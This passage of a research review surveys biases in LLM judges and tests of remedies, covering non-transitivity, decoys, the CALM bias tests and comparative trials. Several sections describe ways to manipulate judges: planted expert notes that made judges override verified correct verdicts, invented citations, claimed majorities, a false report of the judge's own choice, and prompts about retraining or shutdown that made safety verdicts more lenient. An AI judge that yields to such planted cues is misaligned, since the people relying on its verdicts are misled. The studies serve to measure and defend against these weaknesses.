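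Writing the analyses separately helped GPT-3.5 but made no difference for GPT-4o. In a control where GPT-3.5 wrote both analyses in one call, with both answers in view, its adversarial accuracy was 37.6%, compared with 54.2% for PREPAIR.

When GPT-3.5 wrote criteria for each question before comparing the answers, its adversarial accuracy rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, almost as much as with PREPAIR. Combining the criteria with PREPAIR raised it to 58.3%. Criteria can apparently counteract a weak judge's bias toward surface features, but RubricBench found much smaller gains in most newer judges.

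The extra computation is modest when there are many answers, because the analyses can be reused. Ten answers need ten analyses in addition to the 90 calls for comparing every pair in both orders.

### Rankings that depend on one rival

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often the judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline, or anchor, which is GPT-4-Turbo. This works well if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on which baseline is used.

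In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 models and AlpacaEval's questions. For groups of three models, they measured the share of questions on which the judge's preferences were non-transitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share was 4.0% when the models differed widely in strength and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23% in every group.

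Averaging over all the questions removed the full circles, but the win rates still didn't fit together.

| Model | Against GPT-4o | Against Llama-3-70B | Against Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | – | 68% | 68% |

GPT-4o ranks above GPT-4-Turbo when Llama-3-70B is the baseline, but below it when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline. In a direct comparison, the two tie. The one-point difference against Llama could be chance, but a ranking by win rate still places one model above the other. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Many of the changes in rank were probably swaps between models of nearly equal strength.

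Position bias causes some of the non-transitivity. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging judgments over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than showing each pair in one random order. But some cases remained even on questions where swapping the order changed none of the judge's preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's hidden criteria can produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern, similar to what Feng and colleagues call situational preference.

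In tests of different prompts on closely matched models, a structured checklist reduced non-transitivity only marginally, which fits the modest effect of reusing a rubric across pairs in SAGE. Prompting the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity, and allowing ties increased both.

### Round-robin tournaments and the Bradley–Terry model

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compare every model with every other in a round-robin tournament. They combine the results with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one model beats another equal the difference between their strengths.

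These differences must be consistent across pairs. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o are evenly matched, so their difference in strength should be 0. GPT-4o beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, a difference of 0.75. GPT-4-Turbo should then also beat Opus 68% of the time, but it wins 72%. No set of strengths fits all three results, so fitting the model gives the strengths that make them most likely overall. If every pair has the same number of comparisons and Opus is fixed at 0, these strengths are about 0.88 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

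| Pair | Judge's win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-4o | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-4o against Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 71% |

The Bradley–Terry fit spreads the contradiction over all three pairs. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, its ranking is the same as ranking by total wins, so no single rival determines the order. The fit doesn't make the judge's individual preferences more transitive.

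The benefit for AlpacaEval was small. Xu and colleagues compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which come from human votes. After a correction for answer length, the Kendall correlation rose from 0.821 with the fixed baseline to 0.863 with the tournament. With 20 models, the number of misordered pairs fell from about 17 to 13 out of 190. The length correction had a much larger effect, reducing the fixed baseline's misordered pairs from about 35 to 17.

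In a round-robin, adding a model to a leaderboard of M models requires M new matches instead of one. To reduce this number, Xu and colleagues propose SWIM, a tournament that repeatedly matches the new model with one of similar estimated strength. SWIM needs about log₂ M matches, or four to five for 20 models, and its ranking agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the round-robin's did.

The Bradley–Terry model also has limits when people cast the votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that Bradley–Terry underestimates the gap between related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because similar models differ in only a few respects, so the better one wins more reliably. Correcting for this hardly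 changed the leaderboard's order, but it matters to developers who want to know how often a new version would beat the old one.

### The decoy effect

An extra option can change a choice even if nobody picks it. In the classic decoy effect, the extra option is worse in every respect than one of the original two, but not than the other. Its presence makes the option that clearly beats it more attractive.

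Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this with prompts like the following choice of a nurse.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C, the decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

Valkanova and Yordanov tested whether adding a decoy job candidate, C, changes how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between A and B. C has less experience than A in both skills, but more than B in patient care. Adding C should not affect the choice between A and B, yet it made both models more likely to choose A. The effect appeared for all six occupations tested with GPT-3.5, and for all but mechanical engineer with GPT-4. Position bias can't explain it, because the results were averaged over every order of the candidates. Adding a warning about decoys to the prompt didn't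 remove the effect.

The effect occurred even though the prompt fixed the criteria in advance and gave them equal weight. A and B tied exactly under this rubric, but the model had to choose one. So a rubric may not prevent a decoy from breaking such a tie.

An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), found the effect in choices between products with different prices and quality ratings. GPT-4 chose the more expensive product 38 percentage points more often when a decoy favoured it. When the decoy favoured the cheaper product, the increase was only 5 points and not statistically significant.

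Neither study tested LLMs as judges of written answers. Their options had two clearly stated attributes, so it was obvious when one option was worse than another. Written answers differ in many ways, and one is seldom worse than another in every respect.

### Added options in a decision model

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger test on Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before making almost 300,000 calls to the model. Jev had to choose the right label for short texts, such as questions from bank customers. For each text, they added a third label and measured the change in the log-odds between the right label and its strongest rival.

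Every kind of added label shifted these odds. An off-topic label received at most 0.1% of the probability but typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for random variation. In the banking data, adding one label changed the top choice for 5% to 6% of texts, and for 15% when the new label was a paraphrase of the strongest wrong one.

A label similar to the wrong answer reduced that answer's probability and made the right answer more likely, which is the opposite of the decoy effect. However, Rajput and colleagues didn't test a classic decoy, which is worse than one option in every respect, and their results concern text classification.

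Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label made its score almost independent of the other labels, but Jev chose the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. Separate scoring had a similar trade-off, in which removing the influence of competing answers also reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs.

### Added answers in front of actual judges

There is much less evidence on judges that compare answers. Bakshi and colleagues had four LLM judges choose among three answers, two of which came from closely related models. One of these two took votes disproportionately from the other, shifting the log-odds between that other answer and the third by 0.10, enough to turn an even split into about 47.5% to 52.5%. When they compared choices on the same prompt, the shift was smaller and clear for only two of the judges.

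The most thorough test used images. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed five judges sets of three good images for the same prompt, along with a worse one. Each judge had already scored the worse image below the two main contenders and preferred both of them to it in direct comparisons. They tried up to fifty such images with each set, and in 34% to 46% of sets, the winner depended on which one they added. When they used fifty nearly identical copies of a single worse image instead, the winner depended on the copy in only 9% to 18% of sets.

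Adding a single worse image changed the winner about as often as adding a near-identical copy or a grey square, so a typical worse image is not a powerful decoy. Trying fifty different images made it possible to find the few that changed the verdict. The problem is therefore greatest when someone can test many additions or when a training program compares many groups of outputs.

Most of these results concern images, but one judge also showed the effect with text decoys on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of answers to questions about images. According to Chang and colleagues, Tripathi and colleagues showed that a third text answer can reverse a text judge's preference between the other two.

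*Justice or Prejudice?* found that position bias also grows as the judge sees more answers at once. In Chang and colleagues' study, reordering eight images changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice in 62.5% of groups. Averaging over different orders reduced the effect of order but left most of the effect of added images.

Their remedy, Swap-Pair, shows the judge only two images at a time, in both orders, and adds the log-odds from the two verdicts. A third image then can't affect a comparison, but it could still affect the ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If D beats A but loses to B and C, adding D gives B and C an extra win each and can move A out of first place. Before counting wins, Swap-Pair therefore removes any image x if another image beats both x and everything x beats. Here it removes D, because C beats both D and A, the only image D beats.

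Chang and colleagues compared several formats for having Qwen3-VL-8B choose the best image in a group. The percentages show how much of the possible quality improvement each format achieved, measured by a learned preference score for groups of eight and by human ratings for groups of nine.

| Format | Calls for eight images | Learned score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image alone | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
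| All images together, one order | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| All images together, eight orders | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Pairs, one order | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Pairs, both orders, with Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Swap-Pair did best but needed seven times as many calls as scoring each image alone. Showing all the images together in eight orders used the same number of calls as separate scoring and gave better choices on both measures. If nobody can deliberately add misleading candidates, showing the images together may be the better option when calls are limited.

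## Experiments that add misleading information around the answers

Suppose a line above the two answers about eggs credits B to a professional chef. To measure the line's effect, researchers have a judge compare the same answers with and without it and count how often the verdict changes. Since the answers stay fixed, any change must come from the line or from random variation. Careful researchers also credit each answer to the chef in turn. Otherwise, a judge biased against answers credited to chefs would look accurate whenever the credited answer is the worse one.

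### The CALM catalogue

*Justice or Prejudice?* (ICLR 2025) introduced CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), the usual toolkit for such tests. It covers twelve biases.

| Bias | What the test changes |
|---|---|
| Bandwagon | A line claims that, say, 90% of people prefer one answer |
| Compassion fade | Model names replace "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" |
| Diversity | A line gives the author's identity, such as "refugee" |
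| Distraction | A line adds an irrelevant detail, such as the author's love of pasta |
| Authority | One answer gains an invented citation |
| Sentiment | One answer gets an emotional tone |
| Verbosity | One answer gets longer without getting better |
| Fallacy oversight | One answer's reasoning gets a logical error |
| Position | The answers swap places |
| Refinement-aware | The judge learns that an answer is a revision |
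| Chain-of-thought | The judge has to reason step by step first |
| Self-enhancement | The judge scores its own answer |

For most tests, CALM reports a robustness rate (RR), the share of verdicts that survive the change. Its consistency rate (CR) is the share that survive a simple repetition of the original prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract one from the other to remove random variation:

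E = CR − RR.

In CALM's original results, Claude-3.5 repeated 91.5% of its verdicts on ordinary reruns but only 61.0% with an added claim that a majority preferred one answer. The excess E is therefore about 30 points.

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests and three of their own on seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models work like Jev from the previous section, and most are language models retrained to give probabilities instead of text. CALM's other three tests concern a judge's written reasoning or its own answers, so they don't apply to typed decision models.

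Lukassen and colleagues counted a bias only if the 95% interval for the excess lay entirely above 5 points. By that rule, each decision model had a bias on three to eight of the twelve tests. The five LLM judges from 2026 were less affected by remarks around the answers. None had a clear bias towards a claimed majority or a famous model's name, while five decision models were biased towards a claimed majority and three towards a famous name. Retraining may partly explain the difference. A claimed majority changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it. But the decision models also received the request in a different form and wrote no explanation, and either could also contribute to the difference.

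Two of the added tests show how easily a result can mislead. Identity notes such as "refugee" changed about 3 of 100 verdicts beyond chance in the typical decision model, but the neutral note "software engineer" changed about 4, so the small effect evidently comes from adding any note at all. In the other test, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the invented citation was on the worse answer, but fell to 41% when it was moved to the better one. The models were marking down whichever answer had the citation. A test that put citations only on worse answers would have made this look like better judgment.

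A decision model's probabilities help predict which verdicts a remark might change. Excluding emotional tone and citations on the better answer, the tests reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. A remark can also shift the probability without reversing the verdict, which matters if the probability is used as a training reward.

CALM recommends adding protective phrases to the prompt, such as an instruction to disregard the author's identity, but doesn't measure their effect. Lukassen and colleagues instructed every judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. All eight decision models still had a position bias, and three were still influenced by names. Every run included the instruction, so the biases might have been somewhat larger without it.

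Knowing about a bias may not be enough to avoid it. *Justice or Prejudice?* also asked judges to look for biases in a judging prompt, and Claude-3.5 spotted the claimed majority 92% of the time. Yet when Claude-3.5 was judging, claimed majorities changed its verdicts more often than any other cue.

### Labels that name an author

*The Silent Judge* tested author and date labels. Its judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, and both over answers of unknown origin. They also favoured answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the method to six families of labels, including the author's age, race and educational status.

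A judge may also react to the label "your own". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated this reaction from ordinary self-preference by giving the judges no text of their own to recognize. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria.

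Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections after the analysis controlled for selection quality and judge strictness. To test the effect of labels, Chae and colleagues took 40 pairs of selections per judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had given both similar scores. The researchers showed the judge every selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The table gives the average scores.

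| Real author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Selections scored about 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own work than when labelled as someone else's, and the real author made practically no difference. All ten judges scored the same selections higher under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as others', while the rest mostly did one or the other. The size of each shift is less certain than the gap between the labels, because the researchers chose the pairs using the same unlabelled scores that served as the baseline. Chance errors in those scores affect both labels equally, so they can't explain the gap.

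The effect was smaller and less uniform for 90 research proposals written by the same models. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Subtracting the same amount from every score would therefore not correct the bias.

Each judge had a written rubric describing low and high scores, but the shift still occurred. The rubric may have made the shift smaller, but there was no run without it for comparison. Hiding the label removes its effect by definition, and it worked well here because the selections had no style that could reveal their author. Chae and colleagues leave open whether it would work as well for ordinary answers, whose author a judge might recognize without a label.

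### Warnings and second looks

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) test warnings most directly in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. To test false authority, they had a language model add invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and leave the right answers plain. The judge then chose between a right and a wrong answer, with or without a warning that named the bias. In a third condition, the judge chose without a warning, critiqued its verdict in writing for signs of the bias, and then decided again. The table shows how often the judge picked the right answer in this test and in one with a claimed majority.

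| Judge | False authority, no warning | Warning | Critique | Claimed majority, no warning | Warning | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

Warning judges about a bias helped a lot against false authority and a little against a claimed majority, but was unreliable against other biases. Across seven biases and three judges, results improved in 13 of the 21 cases and got worse in 7. All three judges became slightly more susceptible to neat formatting after a warning about it.

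The critique improved results in 20 of 21 cases, though it helped less than the warning against false authority. Claude got 106 of 500 items wrong at first. The warning corrected 62 of these errors and the critique 28. In the critique, the judge often noted that the citation was fake and the claim false, yet concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. It seems easier to discount a citation before forming a preference than to abandon the preference afterwards.

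The warning has to name the right bias, which is difficult if nobody knows which remark will mislead the judge. Yin and colleagues tested a general version of the critique that asked about "any systematic bias". Claude reached 80.8% on false authority with this version, compared with 84.4% with the version that named the bias. They didn't test a general warning.

The false-authority test always put the citations on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would get a perfect score. The decision models in the CALM study did roughly this, and their accuracy fell sharply when the citation was on the better answer. Part of the gain from the warning may come from judges rejecting answers simply because they have citations.

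*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to stop relying on cues such as authority claims. It also tests the models with authority claims that support the correct answer. These claims raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points before training and by 12.7 after, so the trained models evidently hadn't learned to reject every appeal to authority. A similar test would show whether a warned judge still gives real experts credit.

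### False notes to a judge that can check the facts

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misleading note would sway judges that could look up the facts. The judges could run code, inspect files and query databases to check whether an AI agent had finished a task. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict to the one the judge had given without it.

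The note reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the expert and failed the agent. The two Claude judges reached the right conclusion and then overrode it in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals. Smaller judges also invented evidence or stopped looking too early. Brown and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts with and without the note, which reduces random variation, but they didn't subtract the reversals that a plain rerun would cause.

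In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for types of error in failed work, and the effect of an added note depended on its wording. Asserting an error had much more effect than asking the judge to check for it. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and an expert's claim had more effect than another LLM judge's. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a meaningless note of the same length. This suggests a simple precaution for notes that have to stay in the prompt: rewriting "the agent missed a requirement" as "check whether the agent missed a requirement".

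Brown and colleagues also tested light remedies, which reduced the harmful reversals but did not eliminate them. Some helpful corrections were lost too. Reviewers' notes are sometimes right, so a judge that pays less attention to them will also miss real mistakes.

### Opinions from other models

Some AI systems have several models discuss a question before one of them answers. The other models' opinions can affect an evaluation in two ways, by changing the answer and by changing how the judge rates it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated the two effects. A model answered a question, read the supposed views of six people, and answered again. A judge then rated the second answer from 1 to 5 twice, once without seeing those views and once with them.

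The opinions changed the answers. On questions about common misconceptions, measured support for a chosen false claim averaged 14.2% with no opinions, 9.0% when all six people were right, and 32.6% when all six were wrong.

To describe the change in the ratings, Guerra and colleagues add a term to a statistical model whenever judge j can see the opinions:

γ_j × d,

where d is 1 if all six people are right, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong. For Mistral-7B, γ was 0.637. The odds that it gave an answer more than any particular rating were therefore about 1.9 times as high when it saw six correct opinions, and fell by the same factor when it saw six wrong ones. For Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, γ was negative, so correct opinions lowered their ratings and wrong ones raised them. For Qwen2.5-7B it was almost zero.

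Suppose that judges who can't see the opinions give an average score of 4.0 to answers that follow correct opinions and 3.0 to answers that follow wrong ones. The harm from wrong opinions is then 1 point. A judge with a positive γ might give 4.2 and 2.8 when it sees the opinions, so the harm would look like 1.4 points. A judge with a negative γ might give 3.8 and 3.2, so the harm would look like 0.6 points. Averaging the two judges would give the right figure here, but only because their errors happen to cancel.

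The ratings made without the opinions show the effect of hiding them. Hiding the opinions removes γ but not the judges' other problems. Even without the opinions, agreement among the four open-weight judges was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235. Every judge received written descriptions of the five ratings, but the opinions still had an effect. Guerra and colleagues plan to test an instruction to ignore the opinions.

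Giving judges the correct answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the average ratings of known right and known wrong answers rose from 1.59 to 3.30 points. That test included no opinions, so it doesn't show whether a judge with the correct answer would be less affected by them.

### Stated consequences of the verdict

A prompt may also mention what will happen to the model under evaluation. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three judges label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences, one said the model would be retrained if it scored low, one said it would be permanently shut down if it scored low, and one said it would be released to millions of users if it scored high.

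The largest effect was on subtly harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-32B classified 33.1% of them as unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, but only 23.3% when the prompt included the information that high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prompt about release to make the judges stricter.

The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on the two safety datasets, but the falls in their detailed results average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Across 72 combinations of judge, dataset, type of answer and consequence, the share of answers labelled unsafe fell in 46, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. The 9.8-point fall is the largest of the 72, and DeepSeek-R1-32B ran with some randomness, so repeating the experiment would probably produce a smaller fall.

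It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from the consequences. The prompts that mentioned consequences had an extra paragraph marked as important, and no control prompt had a comparable harmless paragraph. In the CALM study, a harmless note changed about as many verdicts as an identity note.

The more lenient verdicts were sometimes more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10.0% of the clearly safe HarmBench answers unsafe when the prompt stated no consequences, and 7.3% when it stated any of the three. The model's threshold for calling an answer unsafe seems to have risen, so it missed more harmful answers but raised fewer false alarms.

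Reading the judge's reasoning may not reveal the effect. A keyword search of 4,560 DeepSeek-R1-32B judgments found no mention of the consequences for the model being judged. Gupta and colleagues suggest hiding these consequences from the judge or training it to disregard them, but they tested no remedy. Hiding them should be easy, since the judge does not need to know what will happen to a model to decide whether its answer is harmful.

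### A false report of the judge's own choice

In psychology, choice blindness is the failure to notice that the option you chose has been swapped for the one you rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested fifteen LLM judges for it. Each judge picked the better of two answers and explained why. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had picked the other answer and asked what made that answer better.

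Nine of the fifteen judges accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Judges were more likely to accept it when their original choice disagreed with the human label, which Wu interprets as a sign of a weak preference.

The judges' first replies were still in the conversation, so they could check a false report of what they had chosen. Four judges accepted the false report significantly more often when their first reply gave only the choice, without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges almost never accepted it in either case. Keeping the explanation in the conversation therefore protects some judges against false reports, but not against open pressure. When the message reported the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and the judge should reconsider,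 the median judge switched to that answer 91.4% of the time.

Fifty people failed to notice 91% of similar swaps, but their task was harder because they saw only the swapped answer, with no record of their choice.

Wu didn't test a remedy. An obvious one is to record the first verdict and ask any further questions in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention it. This would remove the false report, but none of the studies in this section tested it. The risk arises only if a program asks the judge to explain or reconsider its verdict. When a judge reviews an earlier verdict, it may not matter whose verdict it is told it is reviewing. Yin and colleagues told Claude that the earlier verdict was either its own or another model's, and the results differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

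Earlier scores can also remain in the conversation when a judge scores a revised answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares the scores a judge gives when it is shown no history, a note that the answer is a revision, or a note that also states the number of attempts and the earlier score. It concludes that earlier scores make new ones less independent.

### When hiding information works

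Hiding a remark from the judge loses nothing if the remark has no bearing on the quality of the answers. Examples include remarks about the consequences for the evaluated model, and an earlier score when the new one is supposed to be independent. But hiding a reviewer's note that correctly points out a missing file, or a user's remark that they live at 3,000 metres, would remove relevant information. As a compromise, Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate the answer before showing it the extra information, then reporting any change in the rating. A person can then check whether the information justified the change.

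The misleading part must also be separable from the answer. A program can delete the line about the chef, but an emotional tone or an invented citation is part of the answer itself, so removing it means rewriting the answer. The new version may be clearer or leave something out. In the CALM study, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, but the rewriting may also have made the answer less clear. Removing such a tone could make a poor answer look better than it is.

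A self-written rubric can protect against a misleading remark only if the judge writes it before reading the remark. Suppose the judge reads that a professional chef wrote answer B and then writes its criteria for the egg question. It might add "reflects professional cooking practice", and B would win on that criterion. The rubric would now contain the bias, so deleting the remark afterwards wouldn't help. If the judge applied the rubric consistently, in both orders and to every pair, SAGE's measures wouldn't reveal the problem.

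The program should therefore ask for the rubric in a separate call that contains only the question and any context the judge is meant to consider. This keeps the remark out of the criteria, but the judge can still read the remark when it applies them. Chae and colleagues fixed the rubric before any labels appeared, and the labels still changed the scores, so it is safer to leave the remark out of the scoring call too. None of these studies compared rubrics written before and after a misleading remark, so it is unknown how often judges incorporate one into their criteria.

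## Trials that compare several remedies on the same data

Most of the gains described so far come from tests with different judges, questions and scoring rules, so their sizes don't show which remedy works best. Ranking the remedies requires testing them with the same judges on the same pairs. *Judging the Judges*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, compared nine strategies in this way.

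### Nine strategies and five judges

The trial took place between April and June 2025. Its judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, all of which newer models have since surpassed. They judged 400 human-labeled MT-Bench comparisons, 200 pairs from LLMBar, and 375 pairs written to measure position, length, formatting and self-preference biases.

| Strategy | What the judge gets or does |
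|---|---|
| Baseline | A short request for a verdict with reasons |
| Position swap | A second call with the answers swapped; a conflict counts as a tie |
| Same-family panel | Three calls at different temperatures, with a majority vote |
| Mixed panel | Votes from models of different families |
| Rubric | Scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then a verdict |
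| Step-by-step analysis | A written analysis before the verdict |
| Reference | A reference answer to guide the judgment |
| Budget combination | The rubric and the analysis in one prompt, in both orders |
| Full combination | A larger set of these aids |

The rubric has the same five criteria for every question, and no strategy tests rubrics that the judge writes itself. The judge also gives its verdict separately from its scores, so the verdict doesn't have to follow from them. Feuer and colleagues found that such verdicts can differ greatly from the scores.

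The main comparison covers five of the nine strategies. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Analysis | Budget combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
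| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Testing four strategies on five judges gives 20 comparisons with the baseline. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if no strategy had any effect. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. After correction, the budget combination's gains of 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash remain clearly significant, but Flash's gain from swapping and Llama's from the combination do not.

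In some places the paper counts Claude's gain from the written analysis as significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and in others it does not. The third-smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. The gain meets this threshold under one of the paper's two statistical tests (p = 0.0009) but not under the other (p = 0.004).

The rubric alone never produced a significant gain on MT-Bench, and its effect averaged about 1 point across the five judges. Swapping and the written analysis each gained about 2 points on average, and the budget combination gained nearly 5. For each judge, the combination's gain is close to the sum of the gains from its three parts, so there is little sign that the parts strengthen each other. A run with the rubric and the analysis but without the swap would test this more directly, but the trial did not include one.

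With the budget combination, Flash cost about $0.001 per evaluation and Claude about $0.015. Flash's 1.5-point lead is six pairs out of 400, well within sampling error, so the reason to prefer Flash is its lower price.

### Why swapping helped on one dataset and hurt on the other

The results on LLMBar look quite different.

| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Analysis | Budget combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
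| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Swapping lowered every judge's accuracy, and the paper advises against it on such data. But this result is almost inevitable under the trial's scoring rule, which counts a tie as wrong because every LLMBar pair has a winner. A swap can turn a right verdict into a tie, but it can't turn a wrong verdict into a right one. If a tie counted as half right, the score after a swap would be the judge's average accuracy over the two orders, so swapping would neither help nor hurt.

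On MT-Bench, people declared a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs, so ties can be correct. The budget combination helped both judges, although Flash declared more ties with it and Claude declared fewer. Flash went from 17 ties to 65, which gave it a chance to match more of the human ties. Claude at first declared 98, almost the same number as people, but evidently often on the wrong pairs. With the combination it declared 50 and agreed with people much more.

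The written analysis is the safest of the four strategies, since it never lowered a judge's score on either dataset. It did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, perhaps because that model already reasons before it answers.

### Formatting mattered more than order

The trial measured formatting bias by pairing a plain answer with the same content in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the formatted answer minus the share on which it prefers the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The score for position bias never exceeded 0.04.

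That comparison probably understates the effect of order. The position test showed the judge two identical answers, which made it easy to declare a tie. It also measured only the net lean towards one position, not the flip rate. On real MT-Bench pairs, swapping the order raised the share of ties by about 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the judge, because conflicting verdicts were counted as ties. Formatting still had a very large effect on four of the five judges.

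Some of this preference could be reasonable, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to read. Claude always chose the formatted version on maths questions but had no preference on creative writing. In a small check on 30 pairs, two people, one of them the paper's author, chose the formatted version in 57% of their verdicts. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other judges 73% to 97%.

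The budget combination raised agreement with people the most but did little to reduce formatting bias. Claude's formatting score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and Gemini Pro's barely fell. The written analysis alone helped more, lowering Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The combination also made four of the five judges favour padded answers more. GPT-4o's score for length bias, for example, rose from −0.04 to 0.28. The combination's rubric asks about completeness, which may encourage this. The paper recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, but that wasn't one of its nine strategies.

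### Reasoning against rubrics, references and examples

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a reasoning mode with other aids in three small Qwen 3 models. The table shows RewardBench results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The average includes ordinary chat questions, on which the model did well under every condition. Compute is relative to the same model judging without any aid.

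| Help | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
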